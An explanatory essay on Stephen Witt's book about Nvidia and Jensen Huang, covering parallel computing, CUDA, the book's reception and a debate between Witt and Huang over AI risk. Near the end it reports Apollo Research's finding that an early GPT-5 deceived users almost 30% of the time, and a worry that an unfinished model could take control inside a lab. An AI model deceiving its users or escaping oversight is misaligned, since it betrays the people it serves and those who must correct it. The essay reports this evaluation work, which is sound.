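# Stephen Witt's The Thinking Machine: its argument and its reception

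## The book, its author and its sources

*The Thinking Machine: Jensen Huang, Nvidia, and the World's Most Coveted Microchip* (2025) is a book by the American journalist Stephen Witt. It is a history of Nvidia, the company whose chips run most of today's AI, and a biography of Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and led it for more than thirty years. Witt set out to write only the history. He told the podcaster Joel Beasley in Modern CTO's *How Jensen Huang Built the World's Most Valuable Company* that it turned into a biography "because Jensen is NVIDIA". Witt argues that Nvidia came to supply the hardware for AI because Huang spent years backing an unfashionable way of building computers, long before it was profitable. The book won the Financial Times and Schroders business book award for 2025.

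Viking published *The Thinking Machine* in the United States on 8 April 2025. The London Review Bookshop gives 10 April as the date of Bodley Head's British edition. The American publisher, Penguin Random House, lists the book at 272 pages, and the London Review of Books lists it at 248. Most of the difference is front matter, since a library record at the College of Europe counts twenty pages of it in addition to 248 numbered pages. Witt says that about 60% of sales are of the audiobook, which he narrates himself.

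### Nvidia, Huang and the chips

Huang comes from Taiwan and spent part of his childhood in Thailand. In 1973, when he was ten, his parents sent him and his older brother ahead to an uncle in the United States. The uncle enrolled the boys at a boarding school in rural Kentucky that he may have mistaken for a prestigious academy. It was a reform school, Witt told the economist Russ Roberts in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026). Huang went on to study electrical engineering and design microchips in Silicon Valley. While working at the chip firm LSI Logic, he got to know Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem, two engineers at one of its customers, Sun Microsystems. The three planned Nvidia in a Denny's, intending to make a chip that could draw three-dimensional scenes for video games. Their first product failed and the company nearly went bankrupt more than once, but by June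 2024 it had become the most valuable corporation in the world.

The book's argument depends on the difference between two kinds of chip. A central processing unit, or CPU, is a computer's general-purpose chip, and it works through a program's steps largely one after another. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, splits a task into many small calculations and does them at the same time, which is called parallel computing. Games need this because, to draw a moving scene, the computer has to work out the position and colour of a huge number of points many times a second. The result for one point seldom depends on the result for its neighbour, so the chip can calculate them together. Witt compares the CPU to a delivery van and the GPU to a fleet of motorcycles, according to PrometheusRoot's *Thinking Machine*, an unsigned online summary of the book.

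In the Hoover interview he said that about 3% of the silicon in a classic Intel CPU is active at each tick of the chip's clock, against 30 or 40% in an Nvidia chip. But programs for parallel chips are much harder to write. In 2006 Nvidia launched CUDA, a free software platform that lets programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. CUDA runs only on Nvidia hardware. By the book's account, Nvidia's marketing team made up the term "GPU" to sell a graphics card and persuaded a handful of influential reviewers to adopt it.

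The AI in this story is based on the neural network, a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples. During training, the computer compares the network's answer with the right one, slightly adjusts the strength of each connection to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, means training networks whose units form many layers, each passing its results to the next. The work is almost all multiplication and addition, and a chip built for video games suited it so well because much of that arithmetic can be done in parallel.

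### From a magazine profile to a book

Witt grew up in Minnesota, graduated from the University of Chicago in 2001 and hoped for a time to become a computer scientist. As a student intern at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, he applied to join the AI group but was rejected. The laboratory assigned him instead to automatic differentiation, a technique for running calculus on computer code. He thought it so remote from AI that he gave up the field. He told Beasley that he had it "completely backwards", because the AI group's methods led nowhere, while automatic differentiation is now central to how engineers train neural networks.

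Witt worked in finance, earned a journalism degree at Columbia in 2011, and then wrote *How Music Got Free*, a history of music piracy and the MP3 file. That book was a finalist for three prizes, including an earlier version of the business award that *The Thinking Machine* later won. He then had writer's block for about five years and produced almost nothing. He became interested in AI because of ChatGPT. He thought that it wrote better than he did and that nobody would employ him again, and he started writing about AI partly to hedge against that.

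To write about Nvidia, Witt lied to get access to Jensen Huang, and the story has become part of the book's publicity. He told *The New Yorker* that Huang had agreed to sit for a profile, and he told Huang that *The New Yorker* wanted one. Neither was true at the time, and Witt admits to "lying to both sides". The summary of the Modern CTO episode says he "lied his way into six interviews with Jensen Huang", but by Witt's own account the bluff got him a single one-hour appointment.

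Witt credits the other five interviews to his preparation. He says that he read all 700 or so *New York Times* articles that mentioned Nvidia, watched every video of Huang he could find, and listed the questions that other journalists had already asked so that he could avoid them. In a Taiwanese television interview from 2009, Huang had mentioned in passing that he once nearly died in a car accident, and the host had not followed up. Witt opened by asking about the accident. Huang, who expects the same sort of preparation from his executives, invited him back for a second hour. Witt eventually got six interviews, along with introductions to Huang's friends and colleagues. All of this rests on Witt's word, and his spoken recollections can be imprecise. He told Beasley that Nvidia's shares first went on sale in 2001, though his own book gives the date as early 1999. Still, a journalist would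 be unlikely to invent this story to flatter himself.

The profile, *The Chosen Chip* (Witt, 2023), ran in the issue of 4 December 2023. It opens with the day in May of that year when Nvidia's value rose by about two hundred billion dollars, after investors learned that ChatGPT had been trained on an Nvidia supercomputer. The profile already contains the outline of the book. Huang, "a patient monopolist", sold GPUs to gamers, began marketing them for supercomputing in 2006, and staked the company on AI in 2013 because of some promising academic research. Even Bryan Catanzaro, then Nvidia's lead researcher on deep learning, told Witt that he had doubts at the time.

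Witt took eight or nine months to turn the article into a book, compared with five years for *How Music Got Free*. He worked from nine in the morning to nine at night, seven days a week, and needed four months off afterwards. He read every passage aloud to judge how it sounded, and he deliberately ended each chapter on a cliffhanger. He left out some history to keep the pace. He had wanted to describe how Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, and Minsky's allies drove American researchers away from neural networks for decades, but he decided that this would distract readers from the main story. The omission is a loss for anyone who wants to know why so few people saw the breakthrough coming, because the neglect of neural networks explains half of it and Nvidia's chips explain the rest.

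### Who spoke, and on what terms

Huang gave Witt formal, seated interviews. Witt had hoped to follow him silently through a working day, but the company refused. Huang disliked questions about his family and his motives. When Witt asked why he alone of his brothers had done well at school, he replied, "I try not to analyze myself in that way." PrometheusRoot quotes him as saying of the biography, "I hope I die before it comes out". As a result, much of what the book says about Huang's character comes from other people.

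Witt's sources were well placed. Long extracts in an anonymous reader's notes on *The Thinking Machine* show him quoting Huang's two co-founders, early engineers such as Dwight Diercks and David Kirk, colleagues from LSI Logic, and Ben Bays, a childhood friend from Kentucky. Priem, the co-founder who left Nvidia after a long feud with Huang, was frank with Witt. He said that a mediator Nvidia hired had earlier worked with Steve Jobs and John Sculley at Apple, and that she thought he and Huang "were significantly worse". Witt also used court filings, which show that staff at 3dfx, a graphics company that Nvidia beat, called Huang "Darth Vader".

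It is less clear how many people Witt interviewed. The *Straits Times* gives two hundred people, and PrometheusRoot has "close to two hundred interviews". In Israel, the subheading of Hila Weissberg's July 2026 interview with Witt in Globes says the book is based on 100 testimonies from employees. These figures may all be roughly right, because they count different things. Fortune (2025) lists Huang's friends and investors among Witt's sources as well as his employees, so the two hundred people could include a hundred employees, though this is only a guess. There would also be more interviews than people, since Huang alone sat for six.

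Publishers Weekly's *The Thinking Machine* (2025) calls Witt's access "unrivaled". Penguin Random House's claim that he documents Nvidia's rise "for the first time" is too strong, because *The Nvidia Way*, by the *Barron's* writer Tae Kim, came out four months earlier, in December 2024. Claremont Review of Books' *Raking in the Chips* finds that Kim's book focuses more on Huang's habits and sayings as a manager, while Witt's gives a fuller account of Huang's life.

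*What Jensen Huang's biographer sees*, an article by Wu and Chao for Taiwan's Central News Agency, describes the book as the first "authorized" biography of Huang. It does not say whether this means that Huang approved the manuscript or merely that he cooperated. Witt's account of how he won his interviews includes no promise to show anyone a draft. The contents also suggest that Nvidia had no veto over the text, since it would probably have cut Priem's remark about the mediator, and very likely the final interview, in which Huang loses his temper with Witt over the dangers of AI. Nvidia did control how much Witt could observe, and that influence is harder to detect in the text. Some reviewers think the access softened him.

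Huang's own testimony needs care for a different reason. Witt told Roberts that Huang has great anecdotes whose details "tend to shift around a bit over time", and that he tends to revise the past to suit the story he wants to tell. For example, Huang likes to say that the market for Nvidia's first product was worth nothing when the company was founded in 1993, so that only a visionary would have entered it. Witt says this was untrue. According to the book, at least thirty-five rivals were already trying to build a graphics accelerator. It quotes Jon Peddie, the leading expert on computer graphics, who advised Huang to stay out because the field was too crowded. Witt could set Peddie's account against Huang's here, but for private conversations and states of mind the reader often has only Huang's recollection.

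### Where the story stops, and later editions

The narrative ends in mid-2024, with that last interview. Katie Notopoulos noted this limitation in a *New York Times* review that Business Standard reprinted in April 2025. The book misses the events of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that it had reportedly built for a fraction of the usual cost and with fewer advanced chips. Nvidia's share price tumbled, because investors had assumed that better AI would always require more of its hardware. Witt has since told Beasley he heard from inside the company that Huang seemed relaxed that week and happier than he had been in years. This account fits the book's portrait of a man who is calmest in a crisis, but it is weaker evidence than a reported chapter might have been, because it comes secondhand from one unnamed person.

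Vintage published the British paperback of *The Thinking Machine* on 9 April 2026, at £12.99. The bookseller Topping & Company still lists it with a description of Nvidia as "led by its charismatic CEO". Penguin has changed this on its own page to "built by former CEO Jensen Huang". Neither listing mentions the footnotes Witt added for the later edition, one of which concerns Donald Trump.

The book has been translated into several languages. The Hebrew edition came out in July 2026, and Goodreads lists a 408-page Polish paperback, *Maszyna myśląca*. The Chinese edition became a bestseller in China, where Witt estimates that Huang is as famous as Steve Jobs was at his peak. Witt had meant to show Huang's faults as well as his gifts, and the readers he met there surprised him. Parents were buying the book for their children as a model to follow, and teenagers asked him how they could be more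 like Jensen.

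## Did a bet on parallel computing make Nvidia?

Witt largely credits Nvidia's success to its bet on parallel computing. He argues that Huang spent the 2000s building parallel computers when there were very few customers for them, and that when neural networks turned out to need such computers, only Nvidia was ready to sell them. But Huang could have been right to persist without knowing what parallel computing would be good for, and much of the debate over the book's thesis is about how much credit he would deserve for that.

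### Surviving the 1990s

Nvidia's first chip, the NV1, flopped. The London Review of Books quotes Huang as saying later, "Every single decision we made was wrong." He laid off most of the staff, cancelled the second chip and put the remaining money into a third, the NV3. Chip companies normally have a factory make a prototype, test it, correct the design and try again, but Nvidia would have gone bankrupt before it finished. Its engineers instead tested the design on an emulator, a machine that imitates an unbuilt chip in software. A fault in even one of the first real chip's 3.5 million transistors would probably have put the company out of business, but the chip worked.

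Nvidia sold the chip in 1997 as the RIVA 128. The Claremont Review of Books calls it the most impressive graphics card the world had seen, but Witt told Roberts on EconTalk (2026) that it was, even by Huang's own admission, "an inferior knockoff". The chip saved Nvidia because the emulator had cut about six months from the schedule, which got it into the shops first.

The move to parallel computing came soon afterwards and grew out of *Quake*, a shooting game with elaborate lighting. David Kirk, who became Nvidia's chief scientist, proposed it as the best way to handle such scenes. In the book's introduction, Witt calls the move "a radical gamble", because every company that had tried to make a business of parallel computing had failed. Huang put their success rate at "literally zero". Using it to draw games carried little risk, though, because gamers wanted the new chips at once. The serious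 risk began when Huang tried to sell parallel computing to customers outside gaming.

### Why parallel computing kept failing

Matrix multiplication shows why parallel computing is attractive. Suppose two matrices, or tables of numbers, each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying them gives a third matrix of the same size, with a million entries. To find the entry in row 3 and column 7, the computer multiplies row 3 of the first matrix by column 7 of the second, number by number, and adds up the thousand products. It doesn't need any other entry of the answer, so many entries can be computed at once. A single processor would have to do a billion multiplications in sequence, while a thousand equally fast processors could compute a thousand entries each and finish in about a thousandth of the time.

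A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices. In each layer, one matrix holds the incoming data and the other holds the strengths of the layer's connections. The layers have to run in order, but a large amount of the work within each one can be done in parallel.

Most programs are less obliging. The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, pointed out that real scientific problems involve a good deal of data management, which extra processors do little to speed up. Engineers now express his argument as Amdahl's law, which Saylor Academy sets out in its teaching material. If *p* is the share of a job that can run in parallel and *N* is the number of processors, then the whole job gets faster by a factor of

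1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose a job needs 20 hours on one processor, and one of those hours (5%) has to run in sequence. A thousand processors can do the other 19 hours' work in just over a minute, but the sequential hour still takes an hour. The job becomes 19.6 times faster, and no number of processors could make it more than 20 times faster. A hundred processors would make it 16.8 times faster, so using ten times as many adds only about a sixth more speed.

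Parallel machines were hard to sell because customers had to rewrite their programs, which was difficult, and then got only a fraction of the power they had paid for. Meanwhile, ordinary CPUs kept getting faster without any rewriting, until their makers began to reach physical limits.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. AI researchers who get a faster machine tend to train a bigger network on more data, which makes the parallel part of the work grow much faster than the sequential part. If only 0.1% of a job has to run in sequence, a thousand processors make it about 500 times faster. Nobody at Nvidia was planning around this in 2006, but it is a large part of why AI succeeded on parallel chips where so many other uses had disappointed.

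### The lean years of CUDA

According to Witt, scientists found a use for Nvidia's chips beyond gaming before Nvidia did. From about 2001, physicists and medical-imaging researchers were hacking the software of gaming cards to get at the circuits underneath. Huang decided to give them proper tools, which became CUDA. Nvidia drew up a long list of possible users, including weather forecasters and oil prospectors. Researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, were near the bottom.

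CUDA attracted few users, with perhaps a hundred thousand downloads a year by 2008 or 2009. One early machine for medical imaging cost a couple of million dollars to build and had only two customers. CUDA appealed mainly to researchers without much money, because well-funded laboratories could already afford time on conventional supercomputers and did not want to rewrite a million lines of working code.

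Nvidia funded this work with its profits from graphics cards, so gamers were paying for features that most of them would never use. Witt told Roberts that Huang was spending more than $1 billion a year on the effort, and Witt put the cost of the whole platform at $10 billion. Both are rough figures given in conversation, and the first probably includes research that had little to do with CUDA. Investors hated the spending. The share price made no lasting gain between 2001 and about 2012, and activist shareholders bought stakes and pressed for changes to the board.

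Nvidia gave CUDA away for free. Scientists who had learned to program with it could not easily switch to another company's chips, so they would have to keep buying Nvidia's cards. Witt says the company planned this from the start.

### From AlexNet to the Friday email

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer at the University of Toronto, and two of his students were the customers who finally justified CUDA. One student, Ilya Sutskever, was convinced that a neural network could win ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs identify the objects in photographs. The other, Alex Krizhevsky, wrote the code. Hinton told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he bought two Nvidia GPUs for Krizhevsky to keep in his bedroom.

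Krizhevsky trained the network on two GTX 580s, gaming cards with three gigabytes of memory each that together cost about a thousand dollars. The training took five to six days and used about 1.2 million photographs sorted into a thousand categories. In the 2012 contest, each program had five guesses per picture. The Toronto network, now known as AlexNet, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its makers said that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results, which was very promising for Nvidia as a seller of GPUs.

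Bryan Catanzaro was among the first people at Nvidia to notice that researchers were buying its chips for AI, according to Fortune (2026). He proposed cuDNN, a library of ready-made routines for the calculations that neural networks repeat most often, so that researchers would not need a programmer as skilled as Krizhevsky. In an extract published by Air Mail, Witt writes that Nvidia's software team panned the prototype in early 2013, and that Catanzaro appealed to Huang, who cleared his schedule and spent a weekend reading about AI. By the middle of the year Huang was calling cuDNN the most important project in the company's history. He had wiped his whiteboard and written "OIALO" on it, for "once in a lifetime opportunity".

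Then, one Friday evening, Huang emailed the whole company to say that everything was going to deep learning and that Nvidia was no longer a graphics company. "By Monday morning, we were an AI company," recalled Greg Estes, a vice-president. Witt's *New Yorker* profile says Huang staked the company on AI in 2013, while the London Review of Books dates the email to 2014. The extract doesn't date the email, though it says that "from 2014, there was only work". The two dates are compatible if Huang made up his mind in 2013 and redirected the rest of the company over the following months. Estes's line describes a change of priorities, as gamers continued to provide most of Nvidia's revenue for years.

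Kirk told Witt that Huang understood AI "before anybody", which can only be true if "anybody" means people who ran chip companies. Hinton says that the speech-recognition groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google had all turned to neural networks after his group's results in 2009. In 2012, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and the London laboratory DeepMind bid up to $44 million for a tiny company that Hinton had set up with his students. So by the time Catanzaro approached Huang, the evidence was public and large companies were already spending money on neural networks. Huang acted on the evidence quickly and completely, after his own software team had looked at it and said no.

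### Foresight, luck or Silicon Valley?

Witt told Roberts that he "mostly rejected" the idea that Nvidia got lucky. He concedes that Huang did not foresee AI, but says Huang was deliberately trying to make some new branch of science possible, believing that whoever supplied the tools would own the resulting market. After fighting dozens of rivals in graphics, Huang looked for businesses so unpromising that nobody would follow him into them. He took encouragement from *The Innovator's Dilemma*, in which the business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that successful companies fail because they ignore small, low-profit markets until a cheap competitor has grown up there. Huang assigned the book to his executives and hired Christensen as a consultant.

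Intel is the best comparison. People there told Witt that they had seen the value of Nvidia's platform, and Intel had its own parallel-chip project in the mid-2000s. But Intel was very profitable and its investors would not accept lower margins, so it let the opportunity go. Witt acknowledges that these people may be protecting their reputations. If they are telling the truth, Intel had the same idea as Huang at about the same time, and much more money, but was not as willing to annoy shareholders.

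Roberts raised the problem of survivorship bias, since many founders who defy the experts lose everything and never become the subjects of biographies. Every's *Why Is Jensen Huang $120 Billion Richer Than You* argues more bluntly that Nvidia was lucky and "stumbled upon most of the use cases" for its chips, including cryptocurrency mining and AI. Nvidia also didn't invent the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that multiplied demand for Nvidia's hardware. Witt himself told David Remnick, in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, that "nobody saw this coming" when neural networks and parallel chips proved so well suited to each other.

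The evidence that fits Witt's argument least well comes from Hinton. At a conference in 2009, Hinton told about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia GPUs because they made neural networks run roughly thirty times faster. He then wrote to Nvidia to ask for a free one. *Book review*, a post about *The Thinking Machine* on the forum LessWrong, says that Nvidia sometimes didn't respond to his emails, while Hinton says that the company declined. Years later, when Huang gave a talk in Toronto and dated his conversion to 2012, Hinton told him that he had been ignored in 2009, and Huang took Nvidia's latest card from his briefcase and gave it to him. The story is evidence against the idea that Nvidia was scanning science for its next big market. It shows less about Huang personally, since the original request may never have reached him.

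Kirk told Witt that it "took us a fair amount of convincing" to talk Huang into parallel computing, and that the same was true of CUDA. Kirk has an interest in this account because he proposed the parallel chips, but he gives Huang full credit for AI, so he is unlikely to be trying to diminish him. Huang describes Nvidia's success as "luck, founded by vision". The *Economist*'s reviewer, quoted in The Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2025), asked whether Huang was a strategic genius or had enjoyed dumb luck, and concluded from the book that both were true.

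In *The New King of Tech*, a review for *The Atlantic*, James Surowiecki (2025) attributes much of Nvidia's success to Silicon Valley's free labour market, investment in research, immigration and long-term thinking. Witt's reporting strongly supports this view. In the 1990s Huang's team listed the best engineer at each competitor on a whiteboard and worked out how to hire that person away, a practice they called "brain extraction". Several rivals collapsed soon afterwards. Such hiring would have been much harder without California law, which generally doesn't let employers stop their engineers from joining a competitor.

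Immigration mattered too. Huang is an immigrant, and Witt told Fortune that at least a third of Nvidia's employees are South Asian and that the company depends on H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers. On research, Hinton says that neural networks first succeeded with speech because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for large collections of recordings. Nvidia's directors also played a part by keeping Huang in his job through a decade when shareholders had good reason to want him out.

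But Nvidia's rivals had the same advantages. Many of its thirty-five or so early competitors hired from the same pool of engineers, and hardly any survived. The ecosystem helps to explain why a company like Nvidia emerged in California, but not why Nvidia was the one that succeeded.

The comparison with rivals also weakens the case for pure luck. AMD sold gaming chips too, so luck alone would have put it in as good a position as Nvidia. Hinton recommended Nvidia's cards by name three years after the launch of CUDA, partly because their parallelism was relatively easy to use, and Nvidia had spent heavily to make it so. The arrival of AI was luck, but that spending helped Nvidia benefit from it.

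The LessWrong reviewer gives the greatest weight to the 2013 decision and estimates that it was worth a trillion dollars. The reviewer gives no calculation, so the estimate is best read as a judgement that the decision accounts for about a third of the $3 trillion valuation in Witt's introduction. The true figure depends on what would have happened if Huang had turned Catanzaro down. Researchers were already using CUDA and might well have written a decent library themselves, as Krizhevsky had begun to do. In that case Nvidia would have lost a few years' lead, and a competitor might or might not have made use of that time.

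The estimate is a guess, but it is a useful challenge to Witt because it credits a few months of quick thinking rather than a decade of stubbornness. The two are hard to separate, since an equally perceptive chief executive without CUDA would have had little to offer AI researchers in 2013. Huang needed persuading at the start and did not foresee that neural networks would be the reward. But he deserves credit for continuing to fund CUDA when his investors wanted him to stop, and for recognising its best use within weeks of someone explaining it to him.

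### How much CUDA protects Nvidia now

Nvidia still dominates AI hardware. *The Man Behind the World’s Most Coveted Microchip* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, December 2025) put the share of AI tools running on Nvidia's hardware at between 80 and 90%. CUDA explains a good part of this. Weather forecasters had refused to adopt it because they would have had to rewrite their old programs, but neural-network researchers had almost no old programs and built everything on CUDA. Nvidia's rivals now have to ask customers to rewrite their code. Developers also told Witt that AMD's software is not as good.

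The protection is weakest against companies that can afford the rewriting. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and the software to run it, and many outside developers now use TPUs too. Witt acknowledged this to Roberts in March 2026 but still described Nvidia's competitors as five or ten years behind. That is hard to believe of Google, which trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

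China is a different case because American export restrictions have limited which chips Nvidia can sell there, which gives Chinese companies a reason to do without CUDA. Engineers have already adapted DeepSeek's models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. This does not show that DeepSeek can train its best models without Nvidia, since running a finished model on a new chip is generally easier than training one on it. But other companies can now reuse open-source software for running models on Ascend chips, which CUDA's dominance had made expensive to develop. AI that writes software should lower that cost further.

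Huang has argued that Nvidia also has an advantage with suppliers, who expand their factories for it because they trust it to sell whatever they make, and a smaller rival cannot offer them that assurance. Demand has been so strong that in April 2026 even Nvidia's own researchers were short of GPUs, as Catanzaro told Fortune. Such a shortage keeps prices high, but it also leads impatient customers to look at alternatives. Smaller customers will probably stay with CUDA longest because they cannot spare the engineers to switch, whereas the technology giants, which buy the most chips, can.

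## Witt and Huang on the dangers of AI

Witt and Huang agree that AI will change almost everything and that Nvidia's chips made it possible, but they disagree about whether anyone should be frightened. Witt raised the dangers in every interview, and in the last one Huang shouted at him for it.

### The Fear

Witt calls his dread of AI "The Fear". According to a review by a University of Canberra academic, reprinted by Stuff, it was one of his motives for writing the book. It began as worry about his own job and grew. The night before a breakfast with Huang in 2023, Witt watched a video of a robot that stared at its hands and then sorted coloured blocks. He writes in the book's introduction that "the obsolescence of my species seemed near". *Book review* quotes a later passage in which he feels the end approaching for his profession, then for reality, then for consciousness.

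The fear that AI will put writers out of work and the fear that it will help someone start a pandemic need different evidence, because either could happen without the other. Witt tends to treat them as one. When David Remnick asked him on WNYC Studios' programme which jobs AI would eliminate, he answered "All of them", though he thought live theatre might survive.

Witt's discussion of human survival relies mainly on the scientists who made neural networks work. Hinton left Google to warn about AI full time. PrometheusRoot quotes his complaint in the book that ninety-nine very smart people are trying to improve AI for every one trying to stop it taking over. It also reports that Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. Sutskever, Hinton's former student, also sees a threat of extinction. Witt says The Fear has reached "the three most cited computer scientists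 alive".

Their warnings deserve some weight, since they know the technology and gain little by frightening people about it. But they earned their citations by making neural networks work, which is a different skill from predicting what societies will do with them. Yann LeCun, who has a comparable record and has often worked with Bengio, thinks the talk of extinction is ridiculous. PrometheusRoot complains that the book gives LeCun's side much less space.

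### Huang's case

Huang told Witt over that breakfast that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". He said that it only processed data and that he had never worried about it. In other interviews he compared it to a calculator or a turbine. Witt told Remnick that Huang thought arguing against AI was as pointless as arguing against electricity or agriculture.

History supports Huang's view, since people have feared for their jobs with each major new machine and economies have found other work for them. Roberts told Witt in the Hoover Institution interview that he finds this argument largely convincing, though he has other worries about AI. Witt raised with Huang the counterexample of horses, whose numbers fell after the Industrial Revolution. "Horses have limited career options," Huang replied. "For example, horses can't type." His point is that people, unlike horses, can learn a new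 trade when a machine takes over the old one. That argument is weaker for AI, which may be able to learn the new trade too.

Huang kept making this case after the book came out. In Paris in June 2025, he told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said about AI. Amodei had warned that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, Huang said that respected people had done a lot of damage with science-fiction stories about the end of the world. He thought such stories scared off investment that would make AI safer and more useful. This is his best argument, because it rests on the idea that engineers achieve safety by building better systems, as they did with cars and aircraft.

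It is also hard to reconcile with the position usually attributed to him. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says Huang believes there is "zero risk" in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The word "zero" also appears in the book, but in Witt's summary of Huang's view. In 2023 Huang told an interviewer that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop", which suggests he saw some risk in the technology.

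### The last interview

The book ends with a meeting between Witt and Huang in mid-2024. Huang had dismissed Witt's questions about the future so often that Witt brought a film clip to draw him out. It showed the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke in 1964, predicting that mechanical brains would learn faster than biological ones and eventually overtake them. Witt had already shown the clip to other people at Nvidia, who responded with "grand soliloquies", as he told TechStuff's *The Story* (2025). In an extract on Goodreads' *The Thinking Machine Quotes*, Bryan Catanzaro, a member of Huang's staff, predicts that AI will spread through the solar system by radio and will want to take care of humanity, and Witt pictures himself as "a zoo animal for a space computer".

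Huang started screaming. He said that the clip was stupid, that he had never read Clarke's books, and that Witt's questions were pedestrian and a waste of his time. "I feel like you're interviewing Elon right now, and I'm just not that guy," he said. The Claremont Review of Books quotes more of the outburst: "This cannot be a ridiculous sci-fi story." He insisted that Nvidia was "just a serious company" and that he was a serious person doing serious work. The tirade lasted twenty minutes while Nvidia's press officers sat frozen, according to TWiT's *Inside Jensen Huang's NVIDIA Empire*, an AI-written and human-edited summary of another interview with Witt.

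Reviewers disagree about what set Huang off. The *Guardian* says that Witt had asked about new jobs, while Notopoulos's review in Business Standard describes a confrontation over whether AI might destroy humanity. The clip fits her version better, since Clarke was talking about machines overtaking people. But Roberts, who had read the passage, told Witt that Huang sounded disgusted at hearing yet again that AI would take everyone's job. Both subjects probably came up, and each reviewer picked one. Clarke was also fairly cheerful about the prospect, as Witt pointed out to Remnick, so Huang may have been objecting more to being asked to speculate at all than to a prediction of doom.

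Witt writes that the experience made him finally understand the fear among Nvidia's executives, who were more scared of Huang yelling at them than of wiping out the human race. It's a good joke, but it also describes a real weakness, because an employee with serious doubts about AI would have had a strong reason to keep them from Huang.

Witt is less consistent about whether Huang's anger was deliberate. PrometheusRoot says the book presents it as a performance meant to shut down the questions, but Witt told Remnick, "I don't think he can help himself". Since Witt can't settle this, the shouting is poor evidence that Huang had private doubts.

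### Will AI stay under human direction?

"I know how it works, so there's nothing there," Huang told Witt at breakfast. He certainly knew the arithmetic, but that doesn't tell anyone what a trained network will be able to do. The manager who launched ChatGPT told Witt he was surprised that one of the first places to send it a lot of users was a Japanese message board, because he had no idea it could speak Japanese. He learned this only after the release, whereas the maker of a microwave knows what it does before selling it.

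Witt told Roberts in March 2026 that AI can be seen in economic terms, as another tool that makes people richer, or in biological terms, as what might be a new kind of organism. New organisms have often been disastrous for whatever was there before. When algae first filled the air with oxygen, they killed almost everything else alive. According to Witt, Huang's answer is that neural networks imitate biology without being part of it.

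Huang has the stronger argument here. Algae spread because they reproduced and competed, and a neural network does neither unless someone sets it up to. Witt concedes much of this. He told TechStuff that AI lacks a human-like survival instinct because it did not evolve over half a billion years. But he worries that someone could accidentally give it one with a badly chosen instruction. This narrows the dispute to whether AI systems given a goal will pursue it in ways their users would forbid, which is easier to test.

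Researchers were already testing for this by the summer of 2025, as Witt reported in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* (2025), an essay for the *New York Times*. Marius Hobbhahn directs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception. His team got access to an early version of GPT-5 trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless or honest, and it behaved deceptively almost 30% of the time. This supports Witt, since an assistant that deceives its users is not doing what they want. Because the model's training was unfinished, though, the result can't show how often the released version deceives people. Hobbhahn still worries about unfinished versions, because one of them might take control inside a laboratory before anyone has added its safeguards.

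### Does a chip supplier share the blame?

Stuff's reviewer recounts that a journalist once asked whether Huang was the Robert Oppenheimer of AI, referring to the physicist who led the work on the first atomic bomb. Huang was annoyed and answered that he wasn't building bombs. A GPU is a general-purpose chip that can help a doctor read a scan or a criminal write malware. We don't usually hold a power company responsible for what its customers do with electricity. Witt partly endorses this view when he compares Huang to Samuel Brannan, who got rich in the California gold rush by selling supplies to prospectors.

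Nvidia has done more to develop AI than Brannan did to develop gold mining. It wrote the software that made its chips good for AI, and it runs Omniverse, a simulated world in which robots learn to move before anyone builds them. Witt told Remnick that without Nvidia, AI would be about ten years behind. If he is right, the company deserves some of the responsibility for AI as well as the credit. It also sells much of its output to a few very large customers, so it could know far more about what they are building than a shopkeeper knows about his customers.

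It is harder to say what Nvidia should do with that responsibility. It can't inspect every program that runs on its chips, and if it refused to sell to some buyers, they might just go to a competitor. It could support rules that also bind its competitors, or pay for safety research, and Huang wouldn't have to believe that extinction was likely to do either. The book would have been stronger if Witt had put proposals like these to him, because a request to fund particular safety tests is harder to dismiss as science fiction than a clip of Arthur C. Clarke.

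### Business or engineering?

The LessWrong reviewer conjectured that Huang was "mostly reasoning from what's good for his business". The reviewer expected Huang to take the problem of controlling AI seriously only if politics made it a threat to Nvidia, and couldn't tell whether he would then try to solve it or persuade everyone not to worry. Roberts made a similar point more gently, noting that Huang had become worth more than $100 billion by embracing AI.

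Witt's reporting suggests another explanation. He contrasts Huang with Elon Musk, who starts from a vision of standing on Mars and works backwards to the technology. Huang started with the circuits in front of him and reasoned forward only as far as logic would take him. Someone who thought this way would have disliked Clarke's prediction even if he had owned no Nvidia shares.

A financial stake in AI does not reliably make people optimistic about it. Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI and then spent tens of billions of dollars on his own AI, Grok. Amodei warns about the dangers of a product his company sells.

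But an engineering outlook should apply to good news as well as bad, and Huang was happy to forecast a new industrial revolution. Witt thinks Huang expected robots with AI brains to be working in the real world within five to ten years. Huang spent decades telling his staff that Nvidia was thirty days from going out of business, and someone so alert to failure in his own company might be expected to worry about at least one thing in AI. His habits of mind explain why he wouldn't discuss Clarke, but not why he was so much more willing to speculate about the benefits of AI than the risks. On that question, the LessWrong reviewer's conjecture seems more likely to be right.

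### Witt's own answer

Notopoulos complains that the book doesn't answer "the big questions about how AI will change humanity" and leaves readers unsure of Huang's vision of the future. PrometheusRoot has nearly the opposite complaint, that Witt writes about his own feelings when he should be judging the argument. Both complaints are fair. Witt could not make Huang talk about the future, but he could have tested the case for The Fear himself.

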